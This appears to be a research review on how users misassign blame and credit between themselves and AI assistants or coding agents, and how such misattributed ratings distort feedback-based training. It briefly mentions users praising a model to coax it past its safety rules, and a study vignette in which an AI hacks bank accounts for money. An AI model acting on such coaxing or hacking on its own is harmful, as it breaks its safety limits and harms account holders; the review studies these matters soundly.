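In the first study, 391 people imagined that a self-driving Tesla in "Assertive" mode had hit a pedestrian. Half imagined that they had chosen the mode, and half that someone called Alex had. On a scale from −50 (very bad) to 50 (very good), the first group rated themselves −32.6 on average, and the second rated Alex −36.0, a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations. Participants also rated the car as more capable of perceiving its surroundings and acting on its own when they were the owner (3.9 out of 7, against 3.5). Dong and Bocian take this as a sign that people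 held the car more responsible for their own accident than for Alex's. That is plausible, but participants never rated the car's responsibility directly.

The second experiment gives a better test, because it varied how good an excuse the AI provided. The 587 participants imagined that they or another person had to divide $10 with a stranger, and kept $8. Beforehand, an AI adviser called Delphi had judged such a split either ethical or unethical. The average moral judgments were:

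| | Delphi approved | Delphi disapproved |
|---|---|---|
| **Judging oneself** | −11.6 | −18.2 |
| **Judging someone else** | −20.8 | −12.9 |

When the money was split selfishly, people judged themselves more leniently than others only if the AI, Delphi, had approved of the choice. If Delphi had objected, they judged themselves more harshly than others. They shared credit less readily than blame. When the money was split evenly, they judged themselves more favourably than others whatever Delphi had advised.

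A third experiment, with 281 people, extended the result to groups. Participants judged a selfish person of their own gender more leniently than one of the opposite gender when an AI had approved the choice, but not when the person had decided alone.

This suggests that users may blame a model more in their feedback if it endorses their mistaken plan. If the coding agent in the shop example had replied that `ledger.py` was a sensible place for the rounding, the developer would have had a better excuse for the crash. Some of the blame on the agent would then be fair, because it would have endorsed something it had not checked.

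Some users also blame an AI more readily than other users do. Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026), in *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, gave 48 people a scenario in which a human analyst and an AI system produced flawed work. The more strongly participants believed that automation works perfectly, the less they blamed the analyst and the more they blamed the AI. Participants who rated themselves as experts on AI also blamed it more after the error. The sample is too small to establish how large these differences are, but the study gives some reason to expect different users to rate the same failure differently.

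### Taking more responsibility beside an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found a shift in the opposite direction. In four experiments, 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank. The second member was either an AI or a human. An audit then found the team at fault, for example for discriminating against applicants, but did not identify which member had made the mistake. Participants divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher number assigned more of it to the person they were judging.

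That person received between 7 and 14 more points when the partner was an AI than when it was a human. The effects ranged from small (*d* = 0.24) to fairly large (*d* = 0.71). In the fourth experiment, participants judged either themselves or someone called Jo, which makes it possible to see self-leniency at the same time:

| Responsibility given to | With an AI partner | With a human partner |
|---|---|---|
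| **Oneself** | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| **Jo** | 64.1 | 55.1 |

Participants assigned themselves about 10 more points of responsibility when their partner was an AI rather than a human, and assigned Jo about 9 more. But they still gave themselves less than they gave Jo, by 8.5 points with an AI partner and nearly 10 with a human one. They were therefore lenient on themselves in both kinds of team, and no more so with an AI. When they judged themselves, they still assigned the AI about 44 points out of 100, although nothing in the story suggested that it had made the error.

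Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister these experiments, but the effect appeared in all four. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* reports partly similar results from an experiment in which people did a task with a physical robot called Nao. People took more of the responsibility for failures when the robot was their subordinate or equal, but gave more to the robot when it was their supervisor. They claimed more of the credit for successes whatever the robot's rank.

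### Crediting an assistant for a good outcome

People judging someone else's work with an AI can give the AI more credit for success than blame for failure. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver whose car had an AI warning assistant. The assistant was either active or inactive, and the driver either crashed or avoided a crash. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants held the active assistant 86 points more responsible for an avoided crash than for a crash (*d* = 1.64), while the driver's score differed by only 3 points between the two outcomes.

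After a crash, participants held the driver much more responsible than the active assistant, by 68 points. When a crash was avoided, they rated the two about equally responsible, even though the assistant only gave warnings and the outcome depended on how the driver responded. Whether the warnings came by voice or through a vibrating steering wheel made no difference.

In a follow-up, 194 people read the crash story with an ordinary warning system in place of the AI. In the main experiment, switching on the AI assistant had raised its responsibility score by 47 points and lowered the driver's by 28. Switching on the ordinary system did not significantly change its score or the driver's. Participants in the main experiment had described the AI as a tool too, but they still held it partly responsible.

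This generosity doesn't fit the self-serving prediction, but the participants were judging a fictional driver and had no success of their own to claim. They were in a similar position to a hired rater or a manager who sees only a good final result and credits the model for what the user did.

Users can also give software a large share of the credit for their own work. In *Who gets the fame, who is to blame?*, Christoforakos, Borodkow and Diefenbach had 266 people make a birthday card with a design program. Participants rated the program's responsibility for the card at 3.70 out of 5 and their own at 3.18. The program guided them step by step, so their ratings may have been accurate. None of these experiments asked participants to assign credit after repairing a machine's bad work, so they provide only indirect evidence about such cases.

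### Failing to find the cause

People can also blame the wrong party even when they aren't trying to protect themselves. In Parakh and Feigh (2026), *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, 26 people played six rounds of a naval battle game, each lasting up to seven minutes. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, another recommended how many to use for attack, and the player decided. Each choice affected the player's later options, and players saw the final score only at the end of the round.

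Players changed their strategy more after bad rounds than after good ones, but the changes were only weakly related to what had gone wrong. They often failed to identify the decisions that had caused the poor score, and tended to blame one of the two AI advisers. Parakh and Feigh compare this to credit assignment in reinforcement learning when the reward comes late. They inferred much of this from how people played the next round, so some of the changes may have been experiments with a new strategy rather than attempts to correct a supposed mistake. Still, the situation is much like a long coding session in which the program fails only at the end.

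Self-serving bias may persist even when people have better information about what caused an error. *Blaming luck, claiming skill* describes a task without AI in which people had to coordinate their movements with what they saw. They could generally tell whether an error came from their own performance or from something outside it, but they still tended to blame their surroundings for mistakes and credit themselves for successes.

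### Why the results differ

Earlier findings conflict just as much. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) cites studies in which people blamed self-driving systems more than humans, judged humans and AI about equally in healthcare, and blamed a robot less than a human for the same decision in farming.

Part of the conflict comes from the fact that the experiments compared different things:

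| Study | Situation | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren | Students' own answers | Right and wrong answers | Some self-serving bias |
| Coutts and colleagues | Students' own quiz results | A robot and a human partner | Self-serving bias only with a human |
| Meyer and colleagues | Imagined medical visit | Success and failure | People disowned failures and blamed the practice |
| Dong and Bocian | Imagined misconduct | Oneself and others | Leniency on oneself if an AI offered an excuse |
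| Nyilasy and colleagues | Imagined bank error | An AI and a human partner | More responsibility for the human beside an AI |
| Longin and colleagues | Fictional driver | An avoided crash and a crash | More credit than blame for the AI |

Some of these results are compatible. People can judge themselves more leniently than they judge others and still take more responsibility when working with an AI than with a colleague, as they did in the loan scenario.

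The best-supported explanation for the remaining differences is perceived autonomy, which is how free a party seems to decide what it does. Carro and Lagnado tested it on about 160 people with a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts to make money. They varied who had chosen the goal and who had chosen the means, and asked participants to rate each party's blame from 0 to 100:

| Who made the choices | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
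|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the means | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI the means | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose the goal and the means | 49.4 | 73.2 |

People shifted blame to the AI when it chose the means, and letting it choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. In the shop example, the developer chose the means by naming `ledger.py`, so an outsider who read the conversation would probably blame the developer more. If the developer had asked only for rounding and the agent had picked the file, the outsider would probably blame the agent, even if a careful agent would have made the same guess.

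Perceived autonomy also helps explain the results of the loan experiments. Participants thought the human had more autonomy than the AI, and this accounted statistically for about 5 of the 12 extra points of responsibility in the second experiment. Neither a belief that AI lacks a mind nor a feeling that AI threatened people's self-worth accounted for the effect. However, participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so they may have chosen ratings that fitted their earlier verdict.

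Among the people who designed birthday cards, those who saw the program as more autonomous held it more responsible (a correlation of 0.39). Adding a cartoon guide that spoke in the first person made no difference. Perceived autonomy may also explain why people put more blame on a robot supervisor, since a supervisor decides what others do.

Autonomy only partly explains how people assign blame. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking, participants consistently saw the human as more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. People seem to hold humans to a stricter standard than AIs, even when both make the same choices.

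Researchers have also suggested other explanations, which have less support. One is that people respond differently to moral wrongs than to practical mistakes, because they may think only a human can answer for a moral wrong. But in the loan scenario, a harmless-looking filing error shifted nearly as much responsibility to the human (11 points) as falsified client records did (14 points). And people gave the hacking AI most of the blame for a serious wrong when it had chosen the means.

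It may also matter whether the failure is real or imagined, since people have more to protect when they have failed themselves. Yet Ren's experiment and the one by Coutts and colleagues both used real performance and reached different results. Ren's students had read the model's advice on each question, so they could point to a particular error, while Coutts and colleagues' quiz players received feedback only on the team. This difference in information may explain the different results, but neither experiment tested that explanation.

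Culture and stakes may also affect how people assign blame. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, a study of Japanese participants, cites evidence that Japanese people tend to attribute failures to themselves. Its participants could lose only a few dollars, and larger losses might have led them to blame the machine more. Jia and colleagues similarly suggest that losing a treasure hunt mattered too little for their students to need an excuse.

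### From stated responsibility to ratings

Almost all of these experiments asked people to say who was responsible. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that these answers may not predict how people act. A thumbs-down button also can't record shared responsibility. Even a user who accepts 56 out of 100 points of responsibility may still click it, and the response will then be labeled as bad in the training data.

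Meyer and colleagues came closest to measuring a rating by asking whether participants would use the robot again. Each extra point of responsibility that participants took for the outcome was associated with 0.19 more points of willingness in the first experiment and 0.59 in the second, on seven-point scales. The link remained after they controlled for whether the visit had succeeded. This suggests that people who feel partly responsible for a result react more favourably to the machine. However, this is a correlation, and a general liking for robots could have raised both answers.

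Users may also blame the company that made the model. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to their story, participants saw the developer as a major cause and the user as less of one, but they did not see the AI as less of a cause. In Meyer's experiment, people could direct their blame at the medical practice, but a chat user who is angry with the company can usually respond only with the feedback button under the model's reply.

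Experimenters also question every participant, whereas users who blame themselves may not leave a rating. If they don't, the ratings developers receive contain more false blame than the average judgments in these experiments suggest. Measuring the difference requires logs from real use.

These findings give developers a reason to treat ratings from different products separately, though they don't justify a standard correction, such as ignoring a fixed share of negative ratings. A chatbot that follows detailed instructions leaves most choices to the user, while an agent that plans its own work makes many itself. If perceived autonomy affects ratings as it affects stated blame, users will mark the agent down more often for failures that their own vague requests caused. A developer who pools the two sets of ratings could then mistake a difference in how users assign blame for a difference in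 the quality of the work.

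## Estimating how often real feedback blames or credits the wrong party

The closest studies of real use don't directly measure false blame or false credit. Measuring them directly requires knowing how a piece of work turned out, who caused that outcome, and how the user reacted. Logs of conversations and coding sessions contain many reactions and some outcomes, but the researchers who analysed them did not label who caused each outcome and compare that with the feedback. Their figures set loose limits on false blame and show where false credit could arise.

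The false-blame rate is the share of negative feedback that falls on user-caused failures. It can differ from the share of failures that users cause, because users may complain more about some failures than others. Likewise, the false-credit rate is the share of positive feedback given for outcomes that users rescued, which can differ from the share of good outcomes that users rescued.

### Complaints in chat logs

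Studies differ even on how often users give feedback. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to search 148,715 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8% of them. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. The gap probably comes mostly from definitions, since Liu and colleagues count any rephrasing or request for clarification as feedback.

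*WildFeedback* lists nine kinds of user dissatisfaction. One is "unrealistic expectation", which probably includes some failures that users caused. The method still turns complaints into training data by using the response that drew the complaint as the bad example, and the paper describes no exception for that category.

Liu and colleagues checked whether poor prompts explained complaints by scoring each prompt from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity. On LMSYS, the site where visitors compare models, prompts that drew complaints averaged 0.231, compared with 0.311 for random prompts. In WildChat, the averages were 0.317 and 0.314. Refusals couldn't explain the complaints either, because they made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common after random prompts. Liu and colleagues concluded that most negative feedback results from unsatisfying answers.

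That conclusion identifies what users disliked but not who caused it, since users can also be dissatisfied with an answer because they asked the wrong question. The quality score also doesn't measure whether a request is correct. The shop developer's request to add rounding to `ledger.py` is specific, technical and about a real problem, so it would probably score well despite naming the wrong file.

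The comparison may also have missed a real difference. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find the complaints. When they tested it on conversations they had labelled by hand, only about 30% of the messages it marked as negative feedback were negative feedback. A group made up mostly of messages that aren't complaints will look much like a random sample, even if users who complain do write worse prompts.

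Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini answer the prompts that had drawn complaints, without seeing the complaints. A reward model rated the new answer above the original in 86% of cases on LMSYS and 90% on WildChat. It also did so in 88% of cases for random prompts, so the result mainly shows that GPT-4o-mini was stronger than the older models in the logs, not that those models were to blame for the complaints. A better answer might still have drawn a complaint.

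Don-Yehiya and colleagues come closer to separating kinds of complaint, since their filter for personal taste let through only 47.9% of negative feedback. The other 52.1% is not necessarily user error. In the vegan pasta case, the complaint is false blame only if the user forgot to ask for a vegan recipe. If the user had mentioned being vegan earlier in the conversation, the model overlooked it and the complaint is fair, even though it wouldn't apply to anyone else. If the user decided on vegan food only after reading the recipe, nothing has failed and the message is a new request.

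The filter also rejects complaints about tone and requests such as "Make it shorter", which are mostly matters of taste. The 47.9% can include false blame, such as the shop developer's complaint.

The same study also gives a rough upper limit on false blame. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took 1,000 real complaints that had passed the filter and asked models to revise the original response without seeing the complaint. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed the problem in 70% of cases. In those cases the conversation contained enough information for a capable model to do better, so the original response was probably at least partly to blame. Since 70% of 47.9% is about a third, entirely false blame could make up at most about two-thirds of negative feedback.

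This limit is high, and the evidence for it is weak. An instruction to revise a response hints that something may be wrong with it, and the original model had no such hint. A language model also judged whether each revision fixed the problem, and its verdicts on real conversations agreed poorly with a human's. Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.24 for those conversations and 0.81 for answers that the researchers had deliberately damaged. People and models can agree on whether a revision repairs a known fault, but the faults in real conversations are seldom known in advance.

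### Pushback and low ratings in agent sessions

Complaints are far more common in coding sessions than in ratings. The September 2026 version of *SWE-chat* covers almost 18,000 sessions. In those that used the agent Claude Code, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, meaning they made a correction, rejected the work, or reported that the result didn't work. They interrupted the agent on another 4.5%.

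The share of prompts that lead to false blame must be lower than this, because the "correction" label also covers messages that don't fault the agent. The labelling instructions give "you changed the wrong file" and "on second thought, skip the tests" as examples. The first may be a fair complaint about the agent, but in the second the user has changed the plan. A developer who treats both as negative feedback will penalise the agent for following the original plan.

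*SWE-chat* sorts sessions by the user's main pattern of behaviour. Changing the goal midway was the main pattern in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote over 99% of the saved code, and in 8.0% of other sessions. These figures leave out users who changed their minds once in an otherwise steady session, so they could understate how much of the pushback comes from changes of plan.

The labels contain errors. Labels from the model used on the full dataset matched human labels on 79 of 100 prompts when the task was only to detect pushback, and on 67 when the task was also to identify the kind. Identifying the cause of a complaint is harder than detecting the complaint, so an automated count of false blame would probably contain more errors.

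Star ratings show a similar pattern. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) asked users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, for a rating out of five in the chat window after each stretch of work. The researchers read 20 low-rated sessions and found concrete problems, including failed tests, missing software packages and servers that didn't start. Users became more frustrated as they sent message after message trying to recover.

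This is evidence that low ratings usually follow real problems rather than just bad moods, but it doesn't show that the agent caused those problems. A package may be missing because the agent forgot to install it, or because the user gave the agent an incomplete project. The researchers didn't label the causes, and even if they had, twenty sessions would be too few to estimate a reliable rate.

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-INTERACT*, did label causes, though with simulated users. They adapted 75 coding tasks so that a language model playing the user starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's work, and reveals further requirements one at a time. They then had GPT-5.5 assign one or more reasons to the failures in 287 unsuccessful runs:

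| Reason for the failure | Share of labels | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The agent understood the requirement but made a technical mistake | About a third | Agent |
| The agent never carried out an earlier requirement | About a third | Agent |
| The agent misunderstood, or assumed something instead of asking | About 14% | Agent, or both if the request was unclear |
| The agent never received the requirement | About 12% | User, unless the agent stopped too early |
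| A new requirement led the agent to break something that had worked | The remainder | Agent |

The fourth row is the closest thing in these studies to a count of user-caused failures. Raghavendra and colleagues treat these runs as probable benchmark errors, because the agent was marked down for something it had never been told. But an agent can cause its own lack of information by ending the conversation early. One model, Kimi K2.6, usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the user could mention anything else.

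Real users may leave out more requirements than the 12% figure suggests. The simulated user had the full list and was told to share all of it, whereas a real user may not know what the project needs. The figure is also a share of labels, not of failed runs, and one run could receive several labels. Still, it shows that failures involving omitted requirements can be common enough to need their own label.

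People who use web agents give a similar mix of reasons for stepping in. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, had 20 people each complete 20 web tasks with an agent they could pause or override at any time. Some stepped in because the agent had clicked the wrong thing or was stuck in a loop. Others had asked for toothpaste without naming a brand, and realised they had a preference only when they saw what the agent was choosing. In other cases, the website was the problem, for example when it showed a test meant to block automated visitors.

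A log that records only "user took over" doesn't distinguish these reasons. The wrong click is the agent's error, the missing brand is at least partly the user's omission, and the blocked page may be nobody's fault. Guo and colleagues didn't report how common each reason was, so their study shows which labels an audit needs but not how often each would apply.

### Good results that depended on the user

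False credit is harder to find in logs because a satisfied user has little reason to describe the repair. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked 26 students to report on their ChatGPT conversations for two weeks, giving the purpose, the result and a rating out of five. The average rating was 4.19, yet the students failed to achieve their goal in 23.1% of cases. These figures don't show that the students rated failures highly, because averages of 4.7 for successes and 2.5 for failures would also give an overall average of about 4.19.

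The students' conversations with several exchanges failed 2.5 times as often as those with one. Ojewale and colleagues take this as a sign that long conversations often reflect difficulty rather than interest. When a long conversation succeeds, the user may have done much of the work of fixing what went wrong, and a rating of the final answer won't show that.

To find human rescues, researchers have to record the final result and the user's repairs separately. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, do this for repairs made by instruction. They rebuilt 109 coding tasks from real sessions and had a language model play the original user, speaking up when the agent's work called for it. A separate judge scored the final code. The researchers then counted the user's corrections with the formula

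$$\text{User Correction} = N_{\text{correction}} + 0.2 \times N_{\text{nudge}}$$

A correction says that the work is wrong or incomplete, while a nudge only raises a doubt. New requirements don't count, which avoids the problem with *SWE-chat*'s broader label. Three corrections and two nudges would give a score of 3.4. The results for the seven models were:

| Model | Runs that passed | Average User Correction |
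|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

Models that passed more often needed fewer corrections (a correlation of −0.92). If users rated only the final code, their ratings would understate the gap between strong and weak models, because the weaker ones had more help. Even the best model received more than one correction per run on average, so people had many chances to rescue a model's work.

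However, the table doesn't give a rate of false credit. Its averages include runs that failed despite the corrections. It also doesn't show how many successful runs would have failed without a correction, since an agent might have noticed the mistake itself in its next round of tests. Because the users are simulated, researchers could measure this by repeating the successful runs without the corrections and comparing the pass rates.

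*SWE-Together* also misses repairs made by hand. Its simulated users can't edit files, and Wu and colleagues left out sessions in which a person had written most of the final change, where users would have done the most to repair the AI's work.

*SWE-chat* fills part of this gap because it tracks who wrote each line of code. Users deleted about 30% of the lines that agents produced before saving their work to the project. The remaining figures imply that users directly overwrote only about 3%. Users usually deleted code to reject it rather than to repair it. When the researchers checked 100 deletions by hand, 92 of the deleted passages didn't reappear in the saved code in any form.

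The share of tasks that users rescue by hand may still be much higher than the 3% of lines they overwrite, because changing one line can make a thousand others work. In about a quarter of sessions, people wrote all of the saved code themselves. Many of them only wanted advice from the agent, but others may have thrown away its work and started again. *SWE-chat* also notes that agents typically rewrite their own code after the user objects. The log then lists the agent as the author of a repair that the user asked for.

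With web agents, a clearer sign of rescue is whether the user hands control back. Guo and colleagues found that one group of users rarely stepped in, but when they did, they tended to do so late and keep control, often finishing the task themselves. If such a user gives the completed task five stars, the agent may get credit for steps it didn't take. Another group stepped in earlier and usually handed control back, so the agent contributed more to the result.

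In the LMSYS data, the prompts that drew positive feedback had the lowest average quality score of all, 0.181. Liu and colleagues found that many came from people who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it to encourage it to continue. Such praise is misleading, but an audit should keep it apart from false credit because the user didn't repair anything.

### Who bothers to leave a rating

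In the OpenHands study, users rated only about 5% of interactions. Chen and colleagues compared rated and unrated sessions on 15 features, including the type of task, the user's mood and how the agent failed. The only sizeable difference was that users who gave ratings sent more messages. This suggests that users who don't give ratings run into much the same problems as those who do. But none of the features recorded who caused a problem, so false blame could still be more or less common in the ratings than one would expect from the sessions as a whole.

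Suppose, using invented figures, that users caused 300 of an agent's 1,000 failed sessions. Users give a thumbs-down to 6% of the failures the agent caused but only 3% of their own, because some of them recognise their mistake. The developer therefore receives 42 thumbs-down for the agent's failures and 9 for the users' own. The false-blame rate is 9 out of 51, or about 18%, although users caused 30% of the failures.

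The opposite can happen too. A user who has wasted an afternoon on the wrong file may be angrier than one who spots an obvious bug in the agent's code, and so more likely to leave a rating. The developer can't tell from the ratings alone which effect is larger.

Sampling both rated and unrated sessions solves this if the developer weights each group by its real size. In the example, users caused about 18% of the rated failures and 31% of the unrated ones. A developer who pooled equal numbers from each group would get about 24% instead of the correct 30%.

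The 18% describes the errors in the training data if only the ratings go into training. For a developer who wants to know how often users need help with their requests, the 30% is more useful.

*SWE-chat* receives a session only if the user saves work from it, so it misses sessions that people abandoned entirely. The average success score in the collected sessions is 73.2 out of 100. If the missing sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each scored zero, the overall average would be 58.6. An audit of a product should therefore start from a list of all sessions, including those that ended with no saved work.

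### Auditing a sample of sessions

A developer who has access to its own logs can measure both rates with a modest amount of human labelling:

1. List all sessions in a chosen period. Draw random samples from those with negative feedback, those with positive feedback and those with none, and record what fraction of each group the sample contains.
2. Remove the rating from what the labellers see.
3. Ask them to decide whether the outcome was good or bad, and then who caused it.
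4. Have at least two people label each session independently, and measure how well they agree before they discuss it.
5. If a model labels further sessions, compare some of its labels with people's and correct the totals for its errors.
6. Bring back the ratings. Calculate what share of the negative ones fell on user-caused failures and what share of the positive ones went to human rescues.

Hiding the rating matters because a labeller who sees a thumbs-down will look for something the model did wrong. An angry message after the failure can have the same effect, but it may also contain the only statement of what the user wanted. Someone other than the labellers could first reduce it to the facts. In the shop example, the labellers would read that the accounts need unrounded figures and that the rounding belonged in `checkout.py`, but not that the developer was annoyed.

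*MonitrLLM* instead let users define success. Its coders read each student's notes first and counted a conversation as a failure only if the notes or the rating showed that the student hadn't achieved the goal. This is a sensible way to learn whether a user was satisfied, but it can't show whether the rating was fair, because the rating helped to decide the label.

Labellers should be able to attribute a bad outcome to the model, the user, both or neither, or mark it "cannot tell". They should also have a label for sessions in which nothing failed and the user only changed the request. Without these extra choices, they have to attribute blocked websites and changes of plan to either the model or the user. When both contributed, labellers should also note whether the model had enough information to catch the user's mistake, since that determines whether the blame was entirely or only partly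 false.

When the outcome is good, labellers need to compare the model's last version with the one the user kept. With code, the developer can often run the model's version without the user's changes. If it fails and the user's version works, the user rescued the task. Rescues are harder to test for when the user told the model what to correct, because the developer has to repeat the session without the correction, several times to allow for luck.

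Raw agreement between labellers can be misleading. If 90% of failures are the model's fault, two people who always answer "model" will agree every time without having examined anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each person assigned labels at random in the same proportions. In *SWE-chat*, two people labeled prompts as pushback or not and agreed on 94.4% of them. They would have agreed on about 50% by chance, so kappa was (0.944 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.89.

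Labellers are unlikely to agree closely on what caused a failure. In *WildFeedback*, GPT-4 and human experts reached a kappa of only 0.50 on whether a message expressed dissatisfaction at all, which Shi and colleagues describe as similar to human performance. If labellers of cause do no better, the developer should tighten the definitions and try again on new sessions before estimating a rate. Many "cannot tell" labels are also a finding, because they mean the log doesn't record enough to judge whether a rating was fair.

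### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

People can label a few hundred sessions, but a developer may want an estimate for many thousands, or separate estimates for each product and month. A language model can label the rest, though it will make mistakes, as the scores for recognising pushback showed. The developer can still estimate the overall rate accurately if they know how often the model makes each kind of mistake.

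Two numbers are enough. Sensitivity is the share of user-caused failures that the judge correctly marks as user-caused. Specificity is the share of other failures that it correctly leaves unmarked. Suppose that a check against human labels gives a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.8, and that the judge marks 35% of all failures as user-caused. The corrected share is:

$$\frac{\text{marked share} - (1 - \text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity} - (1 - \text{specificity})} = \frac{0.35 - 0.20}{0.70 - 0.20} = 30\%$$

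An example with 1,000 failures shows why this works. If users caused 300 of them, the judge marks 70% of those as user-caused, which is 210. It also wrongly marks 20% of the other 700 as user-caused, which is 140. The total is 350, or the 35% that the developer sees.

| | Judge marks as user-caused | Judge does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User-caused** | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| **Not user-caused** | 140 | 560 | 700 |
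| **Total** | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

The correction fixes the total but leaves the individual labels unchanged. Of the 350 failures the judge marked as user-caused, 140 (40%) were not. A developer who deleted the negative ratings on all 350 would discard many fair complaints and still keep the ratings on 90 user-caused failures.

The corrected share is also sensitive to small errors in the two numbers. Suppose the developer checked the judge on 100 failures, the number of human labels *SWE-chat* used for each of its tasks, and 70 of those failures were not caused by the user. A specificity of 0.8 measured on those 70 cases would have a margin of error of about ±0.09. The corrected share would be about 15% if the true specificity were 0.71 and about 41% if it were 0.89. The developer would need to check several hundred cases to narrow this range usefully.

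Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between groups of sessions. A judge that relies on users admitting their mistakes will do well on polite conversations and badly on angry ones. The developer should therefore check the judge separately on sessions with negative ratings, positive ratings and no ratings. The developer then calculates the false-blame rate by applying the correction only to failures with negative ratings, using the error rates for that group.

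Chen and colleagues use another method that combines a few human labels with many automatic ones. They applied it to star ratings, but it works equally well for labels of cause:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar{f}_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

*Ȳ* is the share of failures that people labelled as user-caused. The two *f̄* terms are the shares that the judge labelled as user-caused, the first among sessions people didn't label and the second among those they did. The weight *λ* is larger when the judge's labels follow people's more closely.

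Suppose people label 400 failures and find that users caused 32%. The judge marks 36% of the same failures as user-caused, but only 35% of a much larger group that nobody has labelled by hand. The labelled sample therefore seems to contain slightly more user-caused failures than usual. The best weight for this one-point difference is about 0.46, so the estimate falls from 32% to about 31.5%.

This method doesn't require an unbiased judge, because a constant error appears in both *f̄* terms and cancels out. Its benefit depends on how closely the judge's verdicts correlate with the labels, and here it would narrow the margin of error by only about 12%. Chen and colleagues report an average narrowing of 39.5%, but their predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with users' ratings, which by the formula should narrow the margin by about 4%. The larger figure is therefore a poor basis for planning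 a smaller labelling effort.

The method also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled sessions come from the same population. Star ratings may break that assumption, since users choose which sessions to rate. Labels of cause can meet it, because the developer randomly selects the sessions that people examine.

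## How misattributed ratings change what a model learns

A false-blame rate shows how many negative ratings are unfair, but not what training on them does to a model. Some unfair ratings leave the model's choices unchanged, while others can teach it a different way of working. The difference is easier to see if the rating is split into the quality of the answer and the misplaced blame:

$$R(x,y) = q(x,y) - b(x,y)$$

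Here *x* is the user's request and *y* is the model's answer. The rating the answer deserves is *q*, and *b* is the average amount the rating loses because of something the user did. False credit makes *b* negative. The effect of *b* on training depends mainly on whether *b* would change if the model answered differently.

### Blame that depends only on the request

Suppose a user's mistake lowers the rating of every possible answer by the same amount, *b*(*x*). When training compares two answers to one request, this amount cancels:

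$$R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2) = \big[q(x,y_1)-b(x)\big]-\big[q(x,y_2)-b(x)\big] = q(x,y_1)-q(x,y_2)$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model, shows that two sets of rewards lead to the same ideal model if they differ only by an amount fixed by the prompt. This holds when training maximises reward while penalising drift from the starting model. The ideal model multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Subtracting the same amount of blame from the reward of every answer to a prompt shrinks all the factors by the same proportion, and the rescaling cancels this out, so the ideal model doesn't change.

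Blame of this kind also averages out in reinforcement learning if the model trains on answers it has just written itself. Researchers call this on-policy training. Each update multiplies the rating by the direction that makes the answer more likely, so the average contribution of the blame, apart from its sign, is

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\, b(x)\, \nabla \log \pi(y\mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla \sum_y \pi(y\mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

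where *π*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y*, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters increases a quantity fastest. The probabilities always add up to 1, so no update can push them all down at once.

Misattributed blame makes the updates noisier. Take two equally likely answers, A and B, that deserve ratings of +0.2 and −0.2. Without blame, every update favours A by 0.2, because raising A and lowering B have the same effect. If the user blames the model for their own mistake and rates both answers 1 point lower, the ratings become −0.8 and −1.2. Half the updates now push A down by 0.8 and half push it up by 1.2. The average is still 0.2, but training needs many more samples to estimate it. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from each rating, such as a running average of past ratings. *Back to Basics* (2024) describes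 this as reducing the variance without adding bias.

Thumbs ratings complicate this result because they have only two values. A mistake can't make a thumbs-down any worse, so it costs good answers more than bad ones. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, study ratings that flip at rates that depend on the prompt. If *ρ*⁻ is the share of good answers that get a thumbs-down and *ρ*⁺ the share of bad answers that get a thumbs-up, the rate of thumbs-up that developers see is

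$$\text{observed rate} = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\times \text{true rate}$$

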